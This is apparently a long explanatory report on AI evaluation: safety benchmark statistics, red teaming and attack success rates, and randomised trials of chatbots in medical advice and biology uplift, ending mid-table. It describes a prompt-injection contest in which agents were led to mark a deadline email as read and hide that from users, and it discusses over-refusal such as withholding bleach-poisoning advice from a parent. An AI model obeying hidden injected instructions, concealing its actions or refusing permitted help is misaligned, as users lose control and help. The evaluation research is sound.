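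In a second example, Yu and colleagues also account for severity and the size of the audience. They tested current chatbots on mental-health conversations with simulated American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Yu and colleagues assume that ChatGPT has 59% of these users and Claude 3%. The estimated burden would help a regulator decide which company to inspect first, but a parent choosing a chatbot would want the failure rate. The estimate is rough, since the language model that graded the responses was compared with an expert on only 30 items and agreed exactly on 77% of them.

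Yu and colleagues also use one benchmark failure rate to estimate an annual legal cost. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of a benchmark's disguised requests for copyrighted text. They assume that a platform receives 3.65 million queries a year, that 1% are disguised requests of this kind, and that 0.2% of the failures lead to a lawsuit costing about $31,600. Multiplying these gives roughly $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. The weakest number is the 0.2%, which is the ratio of copyright lawsuits to takedown notices. Using it assumes that a copyright owner notices every infringing answer and complains about it.

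### Why one refusal score fits poorly

A benchmark average also assumes that its questions measure the same thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with methods from psychometrics, the study of how exams and personality tests measure people. The paper started from Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a suite of five benchmarks. Four of them seem to measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, but on three of those four, nearly every model now passes nearly every item. The paper therefore analysed the fourth, HarmBench, whose prompts request dangerous instructions, harassment, misinformation and copyrighted text, using the results of 81 models on 398 of its items.

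If a single tendency to refuse explains the results, then one number per model, θ, should predict which items it passes. A standard formula for exams is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the item and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Stewart and colleagues fitted formulas of this type to 80% of the results and used them to predict the other 20%. Then they gave each model three numbers instead of one: for direct requests, for requests inside a longer scenario, and for copyrighted text. The best version with one number gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72%, and the version with three numbers gave them about 77%. The second version was better in all five random splits of the data.

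Models' scores for direct requests and for requests inside a scenario had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but their correlations with the copyright score were lower, at 0.45 and 0.60 respectively. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a song or a chapter depends mostly on what it memorised in training, not on whether it recognises the request as harmful.

An average can mislead. Suppose two models each pass 267 of the 398 items. The first fails all 100 copyright items but refuses 90% of the other requests, while the second passes every copyright item but refuses only 56% of the rest. The second is far more likely to help someone who wants to poison another person, despite having the same overall score.

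A single score predicts much better without the copyright items. Splitting the remaining items into two groups improves the predictions only from about 75% to 76% on the same measure. Someone who wants one refusal score from HarmBench could therefore drop the copyright items and lose fairly little accuracy. The audit depends on two language models as judges and on a strict rule that counts anything below a perfect safety score as a failure.

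Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Among models with similar overall scores, the two companies' models differed on 13 items. When they matched models separately within each of the three types of request, only one item still showed a difference. Some of the apparent difference between companies may therefore come from averaging unlike behaviours, although the test cannot rule out real differences in particular areas.

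### These questions, or all questions like them

A score of 80% can describe either a system's accuracy on the questions in the benchmark or its accuracy on the wider population of questions that they represent. NIST makes this distinction in AI 800-3 and uses mixed models to estimate the second. A mixed model estimates each system's ability as a fixed number and treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw from a population. It can then estimate how much the score would vary with a fresh set of questions.

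The two quantities can have very different margins of error. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and a chatbot answers each one 10 times with an average accuracy of 80%. Some questions are much harder than others, so the chance of a correct answer varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, of which 0.09 comes from differences between questions and 0.07 from the chatbot's inconsistency on the same question. The standard errors are then

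Same questions: √(0.07 / 4,000) = 0.4 percentage points

New questions: √(0.09 / 400 + 0.07 / 4,000) = 1.6 percentage points

The 95% margin is therefore about 0.8 points in the first case and 3.1 in the second. Asking each question 1,000 times would nearly eliminate the first margin but lower the second only to 2.9, because reducing it further requires more questions.

Even the wider margin assumes that the questions are a fair sample of some larger set. AILuminate's prompts reflect what three contractors thought malicious or vulnerable users would ask, and no formula can turn them into a sample of real conversations. A mixed model also cannot correct for the difference between answering questions and helping people. Because of that difference, high scores on medical exams have been poor predictors of how well patients do when they use a chatbot.

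### Leaked questions, full marks and too many refusals

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies. The model may then refuse those prompts without being safer in general. Keeping the test set secret helps, but MLCommons has to send the prompts to a company's servers to test a chatbot that runs there. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns that recording such prompts can easily put them into later training data. MLCommons therefore keeps reserve prompts that it can swap into the official set. It also balanced the practice and official sets so that a system should score about the same on both. A much better practice score suggests that the developer trained on the practice prompts. If both sets have leaked, their scores will still agree, so only fresh prompts would reveal the problem.

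A benchmark is saturated when nearly every system gets nearly full marks. The three easy benchmarks in Stewart and colleagues' audit had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, compared with 67% for HarmBench. Including saturated benchmarks in an overall average makes models look more alike than they are. A saturated benchmark can still expose a weak model, but it does not show that high-scoring models are safe, because its questions may be too easy or too familiar.

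A chatbot can also score well by refusing too much. AILuminate does not score usefulness, and MLCommons concedes that a system could pass without producing anything useful, though it expects this to be rare. Milder over-refusal is more likely and can also cause harm, for example when a chatbot won't tell a parent what to do after a child swallows bleach. XSTest, one of the benchmarks in HELM Safety, includes safe prompts alongside unsafe ones and scores helpfulness as well as harmfulness.

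The damage from over-refusal depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, it blocks 900 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. A benchmark containing only harmful prompts would measure the 90% block rate but not how often the filter blocks harmless requests.

Many requests are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. AILuminate nearly always counts a refusal as safe, but for these requests, refusing and answering may both be wrong. The scoring rule has to specify how much help is appropriate when the chatbot can't tell who is asking. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* presents each of 450 harmful-looking requests once in a safe context and once in an unsafe one. About 21 people judged each version, and the benchmark checks whether AI judges agree with the majority.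 An AI judge that sees only the request can't tell the two versions apart, however well it spots dangerous words.

### What fixed questions do well

Yu and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks are inadequate for claiming that a system is safe to deploy. That is a fair conclusion about absolute safety, but developers also need to answer smaller questions every week, such as whether yesterday's update made the chatbot worse. A fixed benchmark suits these questions well because it costs little to run and anyone can repeat it. MLCommons offers an open version of its benchmark with a tenth of the practice prompts and a freely available judge.

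Fixed questions are especially useful for detecting changes, because both versions of a system face the same easy and hard prompts. Suppose an old and a new version get the same verdict on 11,940 of 12,000 prompts. Of the other 60, the new version fails 45 that the old one passed and passes 15 that the old one failed. The failure rate has risen by only a quarter of a percentage point. But if neither version were safer, each of the 60 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 comparisons. Related prompts and random variation in the answers would weaken this evidence somewhat. The developer can then read the 45 new failures and look for a common cause.

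Ranking different companies' products is harder, but it does not require a perfect judge. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every system, large differences between systems will usually still show in the scores. A judge biased towards one company's style of refusal could reverse a close ranking, and Ghosh and colleagues combined several models partly to avoid this bias.

In AILuminate's first results, Mistral Large was rated Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output. If nothing else differed between the two setups, this is fairly direct evidence that the filter stops some harmful answers to prompts like AILuminate's. Mistral's customers would need a second benchmark, made of ordinary requests, to find out how many harmless answers the filter also stops.

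## Red teaming

Red teaming, the search for inputs that make a system misbehave, takes its name from American war games, in which a red team of pretend enemies fought a blue team. Computer security firms later borrowed the name for staged break-ins. Its meaning in AI is looser. According to CSET (2025), researchers, officials and company staff at a workshop on AI testing agreed that the field has no best practices for red teaming, and people often use the term for any test of what a model can do. Red teaming differs from a benchmark mainly in that testers can read each answer and adapt their next attempt to it, as a real attacker would.

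### An exercise from start to finish

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. The targets were agents, which are programs that use language models to read email, edit code or use websites on someone's behalf. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

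The organisers began with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and controls. Their attacker could see the conversation so far and write one piece of text that the agent would read. The goal was to make the agent take one specified harmful action. In one of the 41 scenarios, the agent was sorting a user's email, and the attacker had to get it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user would overlook it. Real attackers usually know less about the conversation, but they may get more than one turn.

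Anyone could take part, and 464 people did, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The web page they used hid the names of the 13 models, so that a company's reputation would not attract or deter them. They had three weeks, which is long for red teaming. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks.

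In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as a success. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply kept the user from noticing. The organisers logged the failures as well as the successes. After removing duplicates, they had 271,588 attempts, including 8,648 successes. Participants had submitted 67,634 of the attempts for judging.

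The organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models. To repair the weaknesses, a company can add a filter, limit what the agent may do, or train the model to resist those attacks. Bengio and colleagues describe such training as a cat-and-mouse game because attackers keep finding attacks it did not cover.

For the retest, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on the original models and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is probably more resistant, but the comparison overstates the improvement, because participants had developed some of these attacks against the older model and nobody had adapted any to the new one. Dziemian and colleagues note that new attacks have broken defences whose reported attack success rate was zero. A good retest therefore needs new attacks as well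 as old ones.

*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) criticises red teaming as episodic, because testers may find a weakness in one version of a system and never try the same attack on the next. Gray Swan, however, has run six rounds of its contest between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.

### Experts, the public and programs

Expert red teams rarely publish figures. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a three-day exercise held in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a security conference, but gives no success rates or costs. The organisers picked the testers from the 30 best performers among 457 people who had enrolled in an online qualifier, part of NIST's ARIA pilot. Two teams attacked products from four companies, looking for six categories of risk. They also assessed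 whether NIST's list of risks was useful to a red team, which takes experience to judge. With at most 30 testers, the exercise would have taken at most 90 person-days of skilled work, excluding travel and preparation.

Public contests find failures cheaply. Gray Swan's prize money comes to less than $5 per successful attack, or about 15 cents per attempt, not counting staff time or the cost of running the models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest that offered $171,800 in prizes for attacks on 22 models.

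A large crowd is also more likely to include someone with an unusual idea. In the 2025 contest, a single participant wrote a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Crowds can bring local knowledge too. For a challenge in late 2024, Singapore's media regulator and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited testers to look for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. An English-speaking team in one office would probably miss much of that bias.

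In automated red teaming, a program writes attacks, reads the target model's answers and revises the attacks. Feffer and colleagues made 22,500 attacks on five models this way, using an attacking model small enough to run on one graphics card. About 17% of the attacks with usable results succeeded.

The most direct comparison of manual and automated red teaming comes from Crucible, a website where the security company Dreadnode sets puzzles such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

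This is weaker evidence for automation than it looks. Mulla and colleagues classified sessions as automated or manual partly by the number of attempts, which averaged 472.5 in automated sessions and 8.0 in manual ones. Users also chose their own methods, and those who can write an attacking program may be better at the puzzles anyway. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise an approach and programs then work through the variations. This is sensible, but their data do not establish it. Users who mixed the two methods solved 63.1% of their puzzles, while those who only automated solved 76.9%, though perhaps people mix methods when they are stuck.

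*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) repeats the usual argument that automation saves time and money. On Crucible, successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6, but the comparison may be skewed because few people would write a program for a puzzle they could quickly solve by hand. Professionals seem wary of the tools. Of the 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automation but did not rely on what was available.

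### Proving that a failure exists

The simplest use of red teaming is to prove that a system can fail in a particular way. One successful attempt is enough, regardless of how many came before it or whether the tester was representative of users. The record has to include the exact input and output, the system version and its settings, so that others can try to reproduce the failure.

A successful attack may not work again, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The original success still proves that the model could be broken, but the randomness makes it harder to test whether a repair worked. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing in a single retest even if the developer has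 repaired nothing. Seven failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time without a repair, so the developer should rerun such an attack at least seven times.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Developers also use red teaming to estimate how often a system fails. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the unwanted behaviour, and compare these rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that an update has helped. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a comparison is meaningful only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it validly. They give the example of a medical trial in which a larger share of patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one. This would not be a reason to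 prefer the new treatment, however large the trial.

To pin down the quantity, they define a threat model with three parts: a success criterion, a distribution of goals, and conditions. With one answer per goal, the quantity to estimate is

α = P[s(L(P), P) = 1], with P drawn from D

P is a harmful request representing the attacker's goal, drawn from the distribution D. L(P) is the system's answer under the stated conditions, and s is 1 if the answer meets the success criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A real exercise can only approximate α because it uses a finite list of requests in place of D and a fallible judge in place of s.

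The attack success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. In the Gray Swan contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its official rate was 8.5% because an attack counted only if the agent also didn't mention the action. A bank that wants to prevent fraudulent payments would care about the 16% figure, since the money is lost whether or not the agent mentions it.

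The distribution of goals covers what attackers ask for and how often. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten of which were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, clearly not in two, and arguably in the other seven. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence of danger. Rates for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare, because the requests on one list may be easier than those on another.

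The conditions of a red-teaming test include what the attacker knows, how the system is set up and how many tries are allowed. Most models in the contest ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 worked 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% of the time with it, so the published rates may not describe the products people use.

### One success in a hundred attempts

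Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working each time. A tester who counts attempts will report a success rate of about 1%. Another tester makes 100 independent attempts at each goal and counts the goal as reached if any of them works. That tester will report

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 63%

With 392 attempts per goal, the figure is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. The study counted the new attack as successful if any of 392 tries produced a harmful answer, but gave the older attack only one try. The new attack may still be better, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

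The same records often give very different success rates, depending on the denominator. On Crucible, 2% of attempts succeeded, but users solved 49% of the puzzles they tried. In the Gray Swan contest, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Across all models in the contest, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but the rate was 12.8% among attempts that participants submitted for judging.

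The choice of rate can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, attacks on system A succeed 1% of the time for each of 100 goals. Attacks on system B always succeed for two of the goals and never for the other 98. The success rate per attempt makes B look twice as bad, at 2% against 1%. The share of goals reached within 100 attempts each makes A look worse, at 63% against 2%. The per-attempt rate is more useful to a company that closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, while the share of goals reached matters more when anyone can download the model and try as often as they like.

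### When the judge errs more on one system

Two exercises may estimate the same quantity and still give misleading rates if the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on the other. The formula for benchmark judges also applies here, with successful attacks in place of harmful answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but its errors lower the first system's measured rate to 46% and raise the second's to 60%. The table keeps the same error rates and lowers the second system's true rate to 40%.

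| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Real successes that the judge misses | 24% | 10% |
| Failed attacks counted as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 54% |

The second system is safer but looks more dangerous, and would continue to until its true rate fell below about 27%. More attempts would not correct the comparison, because they would only make both wrong estimates more precise.

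Differences in a judge's errors between systems may explain at least one reversal in published results. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack on two older Claude models. A rule-based judge scored the attack as working 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. At least one judge must be badly wrong about at least one model, but the scores alone can't show which. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers measure the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method, and correct the rates where the errors differ. This adds to the cost because people must label a sample of answers from every system.

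### Coverage and finding nothing

Red-teamers mostly find the kinds of failure they are asked to look for. Feffer and colleagues measured how much the wording of the request matters by rewriting five real instruction sheets into 45 versions and giving them all to the same attacking model. Attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% of the time when they named a specific physical harm, probably because the model's safeguards are stronger against the most notorious requests. Across all the targets, changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, not much less than the 1.31 for changing the target.

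Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove the examples, so other differences between the original instruction sheets could explain part of the gap. They also did not test people, who may respond to instructions differently from a program. Still, their experiment is a good reason to publish the instructions, or at least a description of them, alongside any success rate.

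When a red team finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret without knowing where the team looked and how much effort it made. Participants in an open contest choose their own targets, so a scenario with no successes may have had thousands of attempts or hardly any. A count of attempts for each scenario would show which. Even then, the rule of three would not apply, because the attempts are not independent. A failed campaign is evidence of safety only if it would probably have broken an unsafe system.

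To check whether safeguards work, CSET suggests letting testers also attack a version of the system without them. If the testers easily break the unguarded version but can't break the guarded one, the safeguards probably have some effect. If they can't break either, they may have lacked skill or time, or the model may lack the dangerous ability. Even a convincing result applies only to that version of the system and those testers.

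### Whether red teaming is for show

Feffer and several co-authors asked in the title of a 2024 survey whether red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". They found little structure or standardisation in the practice, and some of the reports they reviewed mention red teaming without describing the instructions. A company can choose the harms, the testers and the deadline, then announce that it has red-teamed its model. CSET observes that people often hear such an announcement as a promise of safety. The interviews in *Organization Matters* suggest that testing often happens after a product is finished and just before its release, when it is too late to change much of the design.

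Defenders can reply that these faults lie in how companies run and report the exercises, and that companies can fix them. If a company writes down the scope and the success criterion in advance, it cannot quietly redefine success after seeing the results. Full logs let outsiders recalculate the rates. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Retesting shows whether the repairs worked. CSET recommends clearer aims, more openness and regular repetition, which supports much of this reply.

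Attackers can also use a public log of successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on one open model and on none of the commercial ones, and gave the full data to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. That seems a reasonable compromise between openness and security, although AI companies whose models were tested helped sponsor the contest, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper.

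Defenders of red teaming have a strong case that it supports narrow claims, such as that particular testers with a particular kind of access broke a system in 13 scenarios, and that the same attacks no longer work. Their case is much weaker for the claim that the system is safe to release, because a company can set a narrow scope in advance, log everything and retest faithfully without ever examining the harm its users will face.

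## Controlled experiments with people

A red team can show that a chatbot will give dangerous advice, but researchers need an experiment with people to find out whether the advice changes what anyone does. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly assign each participant to a treatment group, which uses the AI system, or a control group, which does not, and then compare how well the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be a fluke is probably due to the system.

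Without random assignment, a comparison mixes the effect of the system with differences between the people who choose it and those who don't. People who ask a chatbot about a headache may be younger or more worried than those who ring a doctor. Mulla and colleagues' comparison of manual and automated red teaming had this weakness.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise use, so the control group needs those resources, which usually include the web. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards, points out that OpenAI has instead used the word for improvements between versions of a model, and Britain's AI safety institute has used it for help given to criminals. "Uplift" also suggests an improvement, although a system's effect can be zero or negative.

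### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice.

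Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of them was a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers preregistered the trial, publishing their plan before they collected data, but after technical faults forced them to replace some participants, they changed their rule for when to stop collecting data.

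When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users. It did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this increase would raise a 33% success rate to 46%. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

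### Where the advice was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see roughly where the models' knowledge went missing.

| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model and participant discuss the scenario | About 69%, averaged over the three models |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

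The first loss occurred partly because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

The second loss was larger. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if participants had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. The chatbots' advice was also inconsistent. When two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

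Exam scores did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario, yet fewer than 20% of the participants who used it for that scenario succeeded. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, and no patient has to act on the answer. The exam therefore doesn't test whether a model asks about a missing symptom, or whether it mentions the right condition clearly enough for a worried person to notice.

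Simulated patients are a cheaper substitute for real ones, but they did not predict the results well either. A language model played the patient, consulted the chatbot and answered the same two questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also behaved too consistently. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Scenarios in which simulated patients struggled to choose the right action were only slightly more likely to be hard for real people, and difficulty in naming conditions was unrelated between the two groups. One likely reason is that a language model describes symptoms more completely than most people do and reads the whole reply.

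This experiment is strong evidence that these three chatbots, used in this way, did not help the British public more than the alternatives. It is weaker evidence about actual patients, because participants were paid £2.25 to imagine their symptoms, and someone in real pain might ask more questions or panic. The control group also had a good free source of medical information, so the same chatbots might have helped people in a country without one, even if their answers had been no better.

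### The same model with medical students

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o but got nearly the opposite result. They asked 68 medical students in Germany to diagnose three written cases of joint and immune disease. Students with the chatbot gave the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students who had only websites and other ordinary resources.

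The users and the task both differed from those in the British trial. The students had studied some internal medicine and could probably recognise a plausible diagnosis. The diseases were also harder to find with a search engine. In the first case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the chatbot group and nobody in the control group got the right answer. Bean and colleagues had chosen common conditions, for which a web search may work quite well.

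The most important difference may be how the students used the chatbot. Roemer and colleagues gave them a standard prompt asking for five possible diagnoses with a likelihood for each, and made them try again if they left out any part of the case. The model therefore always had the facts it needed, which removed the first obstacle in the British trial. The result is better evidence of what a chatbot can add under supervision than of what students would get from it on their own.

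The design may also have exaggerated the benefit. Students in the chatbot group first solved each case without the chatbot and then answered again with its help, while the control group answered only once. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the second look. Still, the chatbot group's odds of a correct answer were 4.4 times as high after using the chatbot as before, and a second look alone is unlikely to explain that.

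In the second case, the chatbot made the students' diagnoses less accurate. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and 73.5% of the chatbot group diagnosed her correctly before consulting the chatbot. The chatbot usually suggested a childhood form of arthritis, and after using it only 52.9% of the group were right. The number who chose the childhood disease rose from one to 13 out of 34. Across all three cases, the students became more confident after using the chatbot, but their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right.

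Roemer and colleagues emphasise that students with the chatbot outperformed the model alone, which was right 71.6% of the time. That advantage depends entirely on the second case, where the model made 28 of its 29 errors. On the other two cases combined, the model was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times. The trial therefore shows that some students can resist a bad suggestion, but it is weak evidence that people and chatbots together generally do better than chatbots alone.

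### A biology trial that found no clear difference

Researchers also use trials to find out whether AI could help people do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt practical biology tasks relevant to misuse. Half could use the internet without AI, while the rest could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with some of their safety filters switched off.

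The main endpoint, the outcome that researchers choose in advance to decide a trial, was completion of a core sequence of tasks. In the chatbot group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. These numbers are far too small to prove that chatbots don't help novices with dangerous biology.

The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with chatbots doing anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it. With two more successes, the chatbot group would have had the higher rate.

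The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Statisticians often plan for 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, using the formula

n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where n is the number of people in each group, p is the success rate without the system and q is the rate with it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would need only about 66 people per group. Detecting a doubling from the actual 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 320 per group, more than four times as many as they had. By their own calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

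*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard for new claims, with a false alarm risk of 0.5%. That would raise the required sample from 320 to about 540 people per group. Researchers who could not recruit more people would miss real effects more often under the stricter standard, which is arguably the worse mistake when the effect is help with a weapon.

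The trial does not show that the chatbots were dangerous, either. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that chatbots raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% probability of being in this range.) Using the same model, they estimated an 86% probability that the chatbots helped at all. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the interval includes a factor of 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

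Even a real 1.4-fold gain would not measure risk. The participants worked on separate tasks in an equipped laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution against concluding that they could have completed a whole project alone. The added risk also depends on the starting rate. If 10 in every million people who tried something harmful would succeed without AI, a 1.4-fold gain would add four more per million. Chatbots might also persuade more people to try, which a trial with paid volunteers can't measure.

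The upper limit of 2.62 is probably the most useful number. It is fair evidence against a very large average effect under these conditions, but it does not apply to newer models or more skilled users. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### Written tasks and practical ones

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with models from about the same period. Novices answered written questions and worked on computer tasks, and those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study had only 57 participants and was only partly randomised, since ten of them alternated between working with and without chatbots. But the effect is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

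The most likely explanation for the gap between the two studies is that a chatbot can supply most of a written answer but can't do practical work. Hong and colleagues' participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the chatbots more did no better than those who used them less. Relying on written tests alone could therefore lead an evaluator to overestimate how much a chatbot helps novices with practical work. As in the medical advice trial, the models in Zhang and colleagues' study often did better alone than with a person, so a more skilled user might get more out of them.

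Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical power at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a trial run of its protocol that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It favours a detailed description of how AI changes what people do, and argues that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Hong and colleagues' experience partly supports this view, because the intermediate steps and chat records explain far more than nine successes can. However, developers use uplift results in release decisions, and Zhang and colleagues mention that Anthropic's trials contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. For such a decision, it matters whether the uplift is 1.2-fold or fivefold, and a description of a few volunteers can't show which it is. Readers seem to need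 at least a statement of what a study did and did not have the power to show, which the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to provide.

### A hundred thousand mammograms

Clinical researchers have run much larger trials on AI systems that do a single task. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram (breast X-ray) a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

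Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93), a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

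Like the biology trial, this one found no statistically significant difference on its main endpoint. Its result is much more informative, though, because Gommers and colleagues ran a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, here 20%. The whole confidence interval lies below 1.20, so they could narrowly rule out an increase of more than 20%. They could not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Hong and colleagues had set no such margin, and their interval would not have met any reasonable one.

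| Trial | Result with AI, relative to control | 95% interval | Largest increase within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
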